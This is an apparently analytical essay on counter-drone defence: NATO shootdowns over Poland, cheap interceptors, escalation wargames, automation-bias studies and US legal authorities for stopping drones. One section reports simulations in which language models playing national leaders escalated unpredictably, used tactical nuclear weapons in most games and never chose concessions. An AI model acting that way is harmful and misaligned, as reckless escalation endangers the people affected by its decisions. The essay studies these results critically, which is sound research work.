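Intercepting drones over Ukraine would give Polish crews more time and keep debris away from Polish houses. But it would also involve NATO forces directly in the air war and remove the advantage of firing over their own territory. More than a year later, ministers still disagreed about it. Großwald's *Signal No. 197 · Poland’s eastern no-fly zone* (2026) noted that three of them had each given a different answer.

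### Who can order the shot

At Wyryki a Dutch pilot fired on the order of the Polish general Klisz. Klisz's authority came from Poland's border protection act and constitution, and he did not need a presidential decision, as VanHerck did for the 2023 objects. Other flights over Poland operate through NATO. Under its air policing mission, allies take turns patrolling the airspace of members that need help, and a Combined Air Operations Centre directs the fighters. A pilot's own government can also restrict what the pilot may do, even if the host country and NATO have both agreed to a shot.

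This arrangement faced a much harder test on 20 November 2026, when three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles crossed into south-eastern Poland during an attack on Ukraine. They hit the ground after about three minutes in Polish airspace. The operations centre had authorised two Swedish Gripen pilots to fire if certain conditions were met, but bad weather prevented them from identifying the objects in time, according to Notes From Poland's *NATO to send surveillance aircraft to Poland after Russian missile strikes* (2026). Poland took two days to confirm that all three were Russian missiles.

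In this case, permission to fire came quickly enough, but clouds kept pilots from identifying the drones in time. Polko's preferred reform, always letting the duty air defence commander decide whether to fire, would not have solved that problem. NATO agreed to send an AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar that can spot low-flying objects from farther away than ground radar can. That should give pilots an earlier warning, though they still may not be able to identify what they see.

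Shortly after NATO announced the deployment, another Russian drone entered Poland. The military had permission to shoot it down but held fire when it turned back towards Ukraine. This was sensible because the drone was becoming less dangerous and a missile fired at it could have crossed the border.

Poland now wants a no-fly zone along its eastern border by early January 2027. Großwald describes the zone as further grounds for firing on objects that pilots cannot see. In effect, an aircraft's presence in the zone would partly make up for the evidence that the Gripen pilots lacked.

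This is statistically reasonable, because keeping other aircraft out raises the share of tracks that are hostile. In the El Paso example, 990 of 1,000 tracks were harmless, and only about a third of alarms were real. If a flight ban removed 900 of those harmless tracks and the error rates stayed the same, the system would raise 9.5 true alarms and 1.8 false ones, so 84% of alarms would be real.

How much the flight ban helps depends on which harmless tracks remain in the zone. A ban does not keep out birds or loose balloons, and a pilot with a failed radio may not know where the zone begins. If the 90 remaining harmless tracks were hard to classify and the system wrongly flagged 10% of them, only 51% of alarms would be real. The zone would still be an improvement, but crews would have to avoid treating it as permission to fire at anything inside.

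Other European governments have also made it easier for soldiers to fire at drones at home. In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament voted to let the army shoot down any drone that violated the country's airspace, without first showing that it was a weapon. Germany had stricter limits. In 2006 its Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because this would have sacrificed the passengers. The remaining law let the armed forces do little more than divert an aircraft or fire warning shots. A drone has no passengers, and in late 2025 the German cabinet backed a bill to let soldiers use force against drones to prevent an especially serious accident.

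Lithuania's broader authority was already in force when birds set off an alert near Vilnius in September 2026, but pilots still flew out to inspect the target first. A homing interceptor would need its target checked another way before launch.

### Cheap interceptors on the eastern flank

The September incursion was a strong argument for cheaper weapons. Dutch and Polish pilots used missiles costing about $400,000 each against decoys made of plywood and polystyrene. The missiles were from the same family that American pilots had fired at balloons in 2023. Poland and Romania have since deployed Merops interceptor drones. Merops is a semi-autonomous weapon when its crew picks the target before launch, even though software steers the last part of the attack.

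*NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is working towards an initial operational capability for counter-drone operations in 2027, when forces could begin basic use. Polish soldiers have trained with Surveyor, the interceptor that Merops launches. On 4 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Poland Asks NATO to Strengthen Alliance’s Eastern Flank* (2026) reported that Warsaw had formally asked the alliance for stronger air and missile defences on the eastern flank after repeated Russian violations.

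Poland's borders with Ukraine and Belarus are about 950 km long. Covering them with a single unbroken line would take 24 Merops crews if each could reach 20 km in each direction, or 95 if each could reach only 5 km, the lower end of the system's range. Neither figure includes reserves, and crews facing 30 drones would want a second chance at any they missed. Merops is also far too slow to chase a Kh-101, so it would have made no difference in November.

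Merops might well have prevented the damage at Wyryki, because its warhead is much smaller than a Sidewinder's and a crew can redirect or abort an interceptor under remote control. But Klisz had good reasons to ignore a drone that seemed harmless when each missile was so expensive and might land on a village. A commander with dozens of cheap interceptors may prefer to shoot at everything, which means more shots at objects nobody has properly identified and more interceptors flying close to Belarus. Cheaper interceptors are therefore safer only if commanders keep the same standard of identification.

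No mistaken engagement by a Merops crew in Poland or Romania appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest event on the eastern flank that year involved a crewed fighter. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 pilot on NATO's Baltic air policing mission shot down a drone over Estonia that had come from Russia but was probably Ukrainian. The officials in charge had tracked it and held fire until it could fall without endangering people or infrastructure, and it came down in a field.

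Because the pilot meant to destroy an intruding drone and did so, this was not a wrong engagement. The problem, as with the CBP drone at Fort Hancock, was knowing whose drone it was. A better camera might identify the model, but it could not show whether Ukraine had launched the drone and lost control of it or Russia had captured it and sent it as a provocation. Latvian investigators considered that possibility after an incident earlier the same month. Estonia blamed Russian electronic warfare and accepted Ukraine's right to attack targets in Russia, so the shootdown caused no dispute with Ukraine.

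### An ambiguous intrusion read as an attack

Poland moved much of the way from an unexplained intrusion to a confrontation. Its officials decided within hours that another state was responsible, called the intrusion an act of aggression and publicly presented a damaged house as proof. They were probably right about Russia's intent, although they were certainly wrong about the house. No fighting followed, mainly because they chose a response they could defend even if they had misjudged the intrusion.

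They might not have had that choice if the missile had killed someone. The owners of the house were reportedly at home, watching the news about the drones, when it hit. Polish officials would then have spent several days accusing Russia of killing civilians, until a newspaper reported that an allied missile had killed them. The pressure to retaliate would have been strongest during those days.

In a similar incident in November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Early reports blamed Russia, and NATO held an emergency meeting. Within a day, Polish and NATO leaders said the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defences. Przewodów is better evidence of restraint than Wyryki because people had died, although the explanation came much sooner.

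Both episodes also show that a defender's own weapons can leave what looks like evidence of an attack. An interceptor that misses leaves a crater and burning wreckage, as the intruder would have. If automated systems fire more often, investigators will need to tell interceptor damage from drone damage quickly. Recording every launch and the interceptor's position until impact would help considerably, and this is easier with software than with several pairs of fighter jets from different countries.

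Holding fire also carries risk. On 7 May 2026 a stray drone, probably Ukrainian, exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia. Latvia's defence minister took responsibility for the failure to shoot the drones down and resigned, and the crisis later brought down the prime minister. Other ministers will remember these political consequences when a commander asks for permission to fire.

Russian officials suggested that the stray drones were a sign that the Baltic states were letting Ukraine use their airspace to attack Russia, and the Kremlin said it would respond if any country did so. The three Baltic governments denied the accusation. On 22 May they and five Nordic countries condemned Russian threats to use force against Latvia, where the drones had crashed.

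## Experiments on escalation and on human supervision of machines

Russia did not retaliate after Polish and Dutch pilots shot down its drones in September 2025, but one incident can't show whether it held back because the drones had no crew. Researchers can test this by giving similar people the same hypothetical crisis and changing one detail. They have run such experiments on the loss of an aircraft, and related ones on how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

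### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) starts from this contrast. The contrast is suggestive, although the loss of the jet may have angered Russia partly because it was the second loss in a month.

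Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia fires a missile at a US reconnaissance aircraft flying over a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

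| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to the wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

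Only seven teams took part, but all three in the crewed-aircraft group recommended strikes and none of the four in the drone group did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

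Some of the milder plans still carried risks. One of the drone teams wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights and threatened strikes if Katunia fired again. The escorts would put pilots within range of the same missiles, so the next shootdown could easily kill someone.

The results support the view that destroying a rival's drone is unlikely to start a war. Mistaken engagements look much riskier, because a counter-drone system that shoots down a helicopter it took for a drone causes the kind of loss that led all three teams to recommend strikes. A defender that made this mistake would have a better excuse than Katunia, which fired deliberately at an aircraft outside its own airspace, but Lin-Greenberg did not test whether players would accept an excuse.

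The games also had no opposing team to respond and no elected leaders. However, President Trump reasoned in much the same way in 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

Knowing that drone losses draw mild responses may also make governments readier to shoot. Lin-Greenberg reports finding this in another wargame, and *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The total risk depends on how often shootdowns happen and how likely each is to escalate. If shooting down a drone were a quarter as likely to cause escalation as shooting down a crewed aircraft, but happened five times as often, the overall risk would be 25% higher. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good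 real ones. No replication of the team experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Machine speed and signals of restraint

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to talk. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players controlled autonomous systems that could act much faster than that, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers called their report exploratory. It drew on one wargame, and without a parallel game at human speed, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation the machines caused.

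The players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to signal resolve. This would be a poor signal with a counter-drone battery, because a rival government can't see which mode the crew has selected. Using the mode as a signal would also give commanders a political reason to choose automatic mode when the threat did not require it.

Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that governments send one another, particularly signals meant to calm a crisis. This is a plausible prediction, whereas the escalation through speed happened during play. A programmer could quite easily make an interceptor hold fire on a drone that is turning back, as the Polish military did in late 2026. A rule for handling a warning from Belarus that stray drones were on their way would be much harder to write, since somebody has to decide whether to believe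 the warning.

Defence analysts use the term "flash wars" for an extreme form of escalation in which automated forces would fight faster than officials could stop them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that people attribute to military AI. They require fast systems on both sides. An intruding surveillance drone normally can't shoot back, so after an interceptor destroys it, a human government makes the next move and may take days to do so.

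A border with automatic counter-drone systems on both sides would be more dangerous. Merops is itself a drone, so if one chased a target across the border, the neighbour's system could reasonably classify it as an attack. The neighbour's interceptor might then cross in the other direction.

Governments can reduce this kind of risk without a rival's agreement, according to experts who played a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to sign or broke them (Breaking Defense, 2024). The game dealt with uncrewed systems meeting Chinese ones, not with interceptors at home. But a published promise that interceptors will destroy themselves before crossing a border would also reduce the risk without an agreement, if the neighbour believed it.

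### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made an error of commission. People can also reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

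*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more, in which some identifying features were hidden.

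After most answers, participants received advice that was randomly right or wrong. They read that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the source had been extensively tested or was still in testing. They could then keep their answer or switch. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants who received advice switched 23% of the time. Other things being equal, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

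Switching is a loose measure of bias, however, because a participant who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. The participants also had little reason to defend their first answers, since they were more or less guessing. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to people closer to the job. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public.

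The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates understate the problem because the trials seem to include many in which the AI was right and nobody could have been misled. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is probably a large overestimate. A rate that high would be a serious problem for any warning system. They counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the rejections seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. If the cadets were as accurate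 in these rounds as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in most of the trials counted as rejections.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, an encouraging result that does not depend on that count. Whether the source was a human or an AI made almost no difference. People who have learned to ask about testing will respond to honest information about an interceptor's error rate, but presumably also to exaggerated claims.

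The cadets are a fairly favourable sample. They volunteered, they were studying at an institution that teaches about AI, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The public sample was surveyed three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

### The operator who can only veto

The experiments represent semi-autonomous weapons better than operator-supervised autonomous ones, because participants judged the aircraft themselves before seeing any advice, and their answer stood unless they changed it. An operator who can only veto sees the machine's choice first, and that choice takes effect unless the operator intervenes, so the operator may never form an independent opinion.

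If an operator has to approve each shot, the weapon holds fire when the operator hesitates, but if the operator can only veto shots, it fires. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same outcome. An operator who feels that way may find it easier to let a bad shot go ahead than to block a good one and be blamed for the damage.

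Time matters even more. In the El Paso example, a system raised 19.8 false alarms and 9.5 real ones. Suppose that an operator reaches a judgement in time for three alarms out of four. When there is time, the operator accepts 8% of the false alarms, which is close to the cadets' rate, and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones. (The other figures are invented.)

| | Harmless objects shot at | Hostile drones let through |
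|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Operator can only veto | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The veto arrangement stops more hostile drones than the approval arrangement, but it also shoots at five times as many harmless objects. Operators had no time to judge five of the six harmless objects shot at under veto. Training that eliminated automation bias would therefore save only about one of them, whereas giving operators enough time would save the other five. The choice between approval and veto depends on whether a missed hostile drone or a mistaken shot would do more harm, and over a peaceful city it is usually the mistaken shot.

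Operators also need more than time and good judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes authority, skill, willingness to intervene and a correct understanding of the situation. It also requires that the intervention be available and address the risk at that moment. A veto that works only before launch does not meet this requirement once an interceptor is homing on the wrong aircraft, which is another reason to let operators abort in flight.

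Reliable machines can also be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who supervise reliable systems for a long time lose concentration and become less sensitive to warning signs. A counter-drone operator might watch a screen for months before anything attacks, and a short survey with ten aircraft pictures does not test that kind of boredom.

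Making the machines more accurate is still worthwhile. If a second sensor cuts false alarms from 19.8 to 0.4, as in the earlier calculation, even an operator who vetoes nothing will allow fewer mistaken shots than a careful operator using the original system. But the remaining errors will tend to be the convincing ones, and the operator will have had almost no practice in spotting them.

*Human-controllable AI* also presents the dilemma that slowing a machine to a speed people can supervise removes much of its value. The conflict is less severe for slow drones than for missiles. Where radar gives nearly six minutes of warning, a system could use most of that time for checking and fire only when waiting longer would make the intercept fail. A late shot leaves no time for a second attempt, so this approach would suit a single unidentified drone better than a swarm.

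### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated conflicts in which agents based on five off-the-shelf language models acted without human oversight. The agents escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research.

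In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

The games included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the model that had made the choice had this information. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was lower but already extreme. The opponent could observe the act but not the intention behind it. A government is in the same position when a neighbour's interceptor has just destroyed its aircraft.

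These results still provide very little evidence about an interceptor's targeting software, which classifies objects and guides the interceptor to them. The software does not have to interpret a rival leader's intentions or decide whether to make concessions. Its errors are misclassifications, such as mistaking a balloon for a drone, and their frequency cannot be inferred from how readily a language model makes nuclear threats in a written scenario. The simulations would be relevant if officials asked a language model what to do after a mistaken shot, but even then they would be weak evidence of what the officials would decide.

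The models are also poor substitutes for human leaders. War on the Rocks points out that players in ordinary wargames bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive. It is also unclear why the models escalate. League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis simulation with AI players, and they answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know".

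### The shot nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how governments would respond to a mistaken shot by an autonomous interceptor over the defender's own territory. Lamparth and colleagues came closest. In their scenario, the US president orders a new weapon into fully automatic mode near Taiwan, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what to do next. But the players advised the side that had fired, and nobody played Chinese leaders deciding whether to believe it was an accident. The weapon was also not defending American soil.

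Other studies address parts of the question. In survey experiments featured at a Cato Institute event, AI use by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected US security practitioners' decisions in a crisis. A foreign government might well, then, respond differently to a machine's mistake than to a soldier's. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy and asked Americans how much they blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. This measures domestic blame, but the risk of escalation depends mostly on the response of the government whose people were killed. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also criticises much of the research on public attitudes to these weapons for relying on US respondents and scenarios with terrorist targets.

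A proper test would have to vary whether the shot was deliberate or mistaken, whether a person or a machine chose the target, and whether anyone was aboard, which makes eight versions of the scenario. With ten teams per version and four players per team, as in Lin-Greenberg's games, it would need 320 experienced players instead of 28, which would be expensive. A survey could reach that number more cheaply, but it wouldn't show how a team's discussion leads it to strike or hold back.

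The timing of information would matter as much as the number of players. An experimenter could give players a false explanation, like the one Polish officials gave for the damage at Wyryki, and let them plan a response. If the experimenter revealed the defender's own launch records only near the end, some teams would probably have ordered strikes already.

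## Who may stop a drone over the United States, and under what rules

Each team in Lin-Greenberg's wargame advised a single commander, but over an American city, four federal departments and some police forces may all have legal authority to stop the same drone, and they follow different rules. Stopping a drone is normally a crime, and since 2016 Congress has exempted one agency after another.

### Why stopping a drone is normally a crime

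Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down ordinarily counts as destroying an aircraft. Gentler methods break other laws. C-UAS Hub's *Title 10 U.S. Code Section 130i* names most of them, and the Congressional Research Service explains which methods they affect:

| Method | Laws it may break |
|---|---|
| Listening to the drone's control link | Wiretap law, and the law on recording who is communicating with whom |
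| Jamming or sending false signals | Radio law, and the ban on interfering with satellites |
| Hacking in and taking over | Computer fraud law, and possibly the law on aircraft piracy |
| Shooting it down | The ban on destroying aircraft |

Police can use radar, cameras and microphones without an exemption because these don't intercept anyone's communications, although a radar may need a radio licence. Devices that listen to a drone's control link do raise legal problems, but they are also the sensors most likely to reveal where the operator is standing, and therefore whether a drone over a stadium belongs to a fan in the car park.

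The exemptions all list the same six actions. The agency may detect and track the drone, including by intercepting its control link. It may warn the operator, disrupt the link, take control of the drone, confiscate it, or use "reasonable force" to disable or destroy it. The exemptions differ in who may take these actions, where, and against what kind of threat.

### The federal exemptions

The Pentagon's exemption is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It applies only to "covered" facilities and assets in the United States, which must serve one of eleven kinds of mission, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. Many ordinary bases qualify only under a category for sites closed to the public, and the Pentagon must certify each one as critical to national defence.

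Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general visited 10 sites where drones had intruded and found that several weren't covered, which limited what they could do about the drones. The inspectors also found that some commanders didn't know whether their base was covered.

Congress left the definition of a "threat" in section 130i to the Defense Secretary, who must consult the Transportation Secretary. The Pentagon can therefore lower the threshold for using force by changing its own policy, without a vote in Congress.

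The Pentagon must also coordinate with the FAA before it issues guidance or uses the section in a way that might affect aviation safety. If the Transportation Secretary warns of harm to civil aviation, the Pentagon must "consult" on reducing it, but the section does not require it to stop. That supports the Pentagon's position in the El Paso dispute that it needed the FAA's coordination, not its approval. But the section leaves the FAA's powers intact, including the power to close airspace. Each side can therefore act without the other's consent, which is roughly what happened in February 2026.

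The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have a separate exemption under section 124n of title 6 of the U.S. Code. Until December 2025, they could act only to protect covered sites and missions, including border facilities, federal prisons, courts and major public events. They may now also act when necessary "to enforce the law" or "protect the public", which could apply almost anywhere.

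CBP is part of Homeland Security and has its own authority under section 124n. Its personnel were probably acting under that section when they fired the Army's laser near El Paso, though the Pentagon would normally use the weapon under a different law.

The Energy Department protects nuclear weapons sites and laboratories under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Certain Nuclear Facilities and Assets From Unmanned Aircraft*. This is the shortest of the exemptions and gives the department the most discretion. It expressly lets the department take control of a drone and sets aside every federal crime in title 18, but it doesn't mention the aircraft piracy law, which is in title 49. It also lacks section 130i's instruction to consider injury, property damage and a warning to the operator before using force.

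| Who may act | To protect what | Against what | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Covered military sites and assets | A threat, as the Pentagon defines it | 31 December 2030 |
| Homeland Security and Justice | Covered sites, missions and events, and now the public generally | A credible threat, or whatever enforcing the law or protecting the public requires | 30 September 2031 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons sites and laboratories | A threat, as the department defines it | No date set |
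| Certified state and local police and prison agencies | People, facilities, large events, critical infrastructure and prisons | A credible threat | 31 December 2031 |

### Police training and the credible-threat test

The authority in the last row of the table is new. Congress gave it to state and local forces in the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence bill that became law on 18 December 2025. Homeland Security and Justice put it into effect on 1 July 2026 with an interim rule, which is now in the Code of Federal Regulations, beginning with *Purpose and scope*.

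Officers who only detect drones and warn their operators can qualify online. Those who jam, seize or destroy drones must attend a two-week residential course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama. By 1 July the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That averages about 1.3 officers per agency, too few to cover every shift, so for now most police forces will have to ask a federal team for help.

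Officers may act against a drone only if a reasonable person with their training would conclude, from the "totality of circumstances", that it poses a risk they can put into words. They need some present sign that this particular drone is dangerous. A history of illegal flights at the same place can support the judgement but isn't enough on its own.

Police must also use the least disruptive method that will work, and must not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does. Officers would often have to leave a drone alone while it is above a crowd, because a jammed drone may fall.

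The certified person closest to the situation must judge the threat in real time, and a certified operator must personally give the command that stops the drone. An uncertified operator may not give it, even under a certified colleague's supervision. Read literally, the rule also excludes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the machine would give the command itself. None of the federal exemptions contains such a requirement. The rule allows people without the higher certification to monitor sensors and rank threats, and police could presumably use software to help them do so.

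Police do most of the paperwork before an operation. According to *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they must notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation that might involve stopping drones and submit a signed plan at least 7 days before. They also coordinate with the FAA through a federal portal. They must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop drones, or as soon as practical after that. If they act against a drone, they have 48 hours to report what they did.

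Advance planning works better for scheduled events, such as football matches, than for unexpected drones. Prisons and other permanent sites can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year, but a small police force that suddenly finds a drone over a street fair probably won't have the plan, equipment or officer it needs.

Anyone authorised under section 124n who knowingly skips the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation or lose the authority to act. As worded, the penalty could apply to Homeland Security personnel, but not to soldiers acting under section 130i.

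### Whether police may jam

SAFER SKIES sets aside the same criminal laws for police as for the federal departments, but it does not mention section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids wilful interference with licensed radio communications. The omission is awkward because SAFER SKIES expressly lets police interfere with a drone's control signals.

On 2 July 2026, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, addressed the ban on jamming in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026). The ban applies to any "person", and courts presume that this word excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so federal agencies may jam. Police forces do count as persons, so the staff relied on derivative immunity, a doctrine that protects people who act for the government within authority it has validly given them. They reasoned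 that police qualify because the federal government trains them, approves their equipment and checks how they use it.

The same day, FCC staff gave police nationwide permission to transmit with approved counter-drone systems for 180 days (*Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement*, 2026). The permission expires in late December 2026 unless the FCC renews it.

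CTIA, the US mobile phone industry's trade association, filed petitions on 3 August against these and two related FCC decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that Congress chose not to exempt police from section 333 and that the FCC can't exempt them itself. It also argues that derivative immunity covers only agents of the federal government, whereas the July rule describes police as acting independently.

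The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because a police official approves the operation and a police officer decides whether to act. Police also have a simpler defence, because Congress specifically allowed them to interfere with control signals, and a ban on doing so would make that part of the Act nearly useless. The FCC staff mentioned this defence but did not rule on it. Courts are reluctant to find that one law has implicitly overridden another, but they accept it when the two directly contradict each other.

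CTIA's practical requests are easier to support. It wants police to warn affected radio users or get their approval before using a jammer, and "stop buzzer" rules requiring someone to be reachable to shut off a harmful transmission. It would also like the FCC to start with a monitored pilot programme. A jammer that disrupts emergency calls near a stadium would do damage even if the officer had identified the drone correctly. If CTIA won outright, though, police would lose jamming and radio takeover, and might turn to methods more likely to drop debris on people.

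### The Pentagon's December 2025 guidance

The Defense Secretary signed new counter-drone guidance for bases on 8 December 2025. It replaced about ten older memoranda, according to a Pentagon fact sheet quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Task & Purpose reported that the earlier policy allowed commanders to shoot down drones near bases only if the drones posed a "direct threat". The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* summarises the changes.

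A base commander can now treat unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat. This lowers the threshold for firing, because a drone that only takes pictures, like the Chinese balloon in 2023, shows no hostile intent.

Most small drones carry a camera, so the crew have to judge whether the operator is spying, filming scenery or passing by. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the director of JIATF-401, described the change more broadly than the written summary does, saying that unauthorised flights "are a surveillance threat even before they breach an installation perimeter". That comes close to treating every unauthorised flight as spying. A lower threshold also makes a crew more likely to shoot down a foreign government's drone.

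Section 130i allows only necessary actions, so a threat does not automatically justify destroying the drone. The Pentagon's guidance must require commanders to consider injuries, property damage and, where practicable, a warning. Instead of destroying a camera drone, a commander could jam it or send guards to find its owner.

The "totality of circumstances" test could make a commander more or less likely to fire. A commander might hold fire because a delivery company has reported a lost drone, or might fire on a combination of signs that would each have been too weak under the old "direct threat" standard. In practice the test probably lowers the threshold for firing, because it lets weak evidence add up where the old standard required something specific.

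Weak signs that a drone is hostile can be counted as separate evidence only if they are independent. In an invented example, 1% of the drones near a base are hostile, and three signs (entering closed airspace, heading for the base and ignoring a warning) are each five times as common among hostile drones as among harmless ones. A drone that shows one sign has about a 5% chance of being hostile, and one that shows all three has a 56% chance if the signs are independent. But a hobby drone may show all three simply because it has lost its radio link. If the signs always occur together, the chance is still about 5% for a drone that shows all three. A commander, or a program that scores threats, could easily count the lost link as three separate signs of hostility.

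Police and the military both use a "totality of circumstances" test, but the police version requires a current sign of danger from the particular drone. The Pentagon's summary mentions no such requirement, so soldiers and police could reach different conclusions about the same drone.

Removing the old "fence-line" limit exposes more drones to a possible shot, though it doesn't reduce the evidence a commander needs. Each extra kilometre also gives crews 36 more seconds against a drone flying at 100 km/h. They will make fewer mistakes if they use that time to check the target, but if they fire sooner instead, they will hit more drones that were only passing, and the debris will land outside the base.

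The fact sheet extends this protection to mobile assets. An FAA notice also declares "national defense airspace" around some military, Energy and Homeland Security facilities and around moving assets, including vessels and vehicle convoys. A hobbyist could therefore be flying legally until a convoy drove past. Autonomy Global's *Roving No‑Drone Zones or Rogue Authority* points out that this airspace extends beyond the list of covered facilities, which would not automatically include even the Air Force Academy. A drone in forbidden airspace may therefore be near a base whose commander has no authority under section 130i to stop it.

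The heads of the armed services can now designate covered sites and delegate that task to their service chiefs. More bases will be able to stop drones as a result, though the threshold for doing so at any one base stays the same. The change addresses the inspector general's complaint fairly directly.

Sharing drone tracks and sensor data with Homeland Security and Justice should reduce mistaken shots without changing the threshold. The guidance authorises this sharing, but the summary doesn't say it is required. The guidance was about eleven weeks old when soldiers shot down CBP's drone near Fort Hancock, and they could not have identified the drone's owner from a shared radar track alone.

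The guidance also lets trained and certified contractors operate counter-drone systems, with no change to the evidence required. Contractors could make crews more experienced, because soldiers change posts often and a contractor might run the same equipment for years. Local police can't use contractors this way, because the July rule limits their authority to officers and employees.

Commanders had 60 days to issue procedures for their own sites. If the 60 days ran from the signing, the deadline was 6 February 2026, three days before the shot near El Paso. These procedures could raise or lower the threshold, depending on who writes them. Local rules are sensible, since a base beside an airport has different problems from a desert test range, but a police force or air traffic control centre with several bases nearby may have to learn several sets.

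### The November 2026 memorandum

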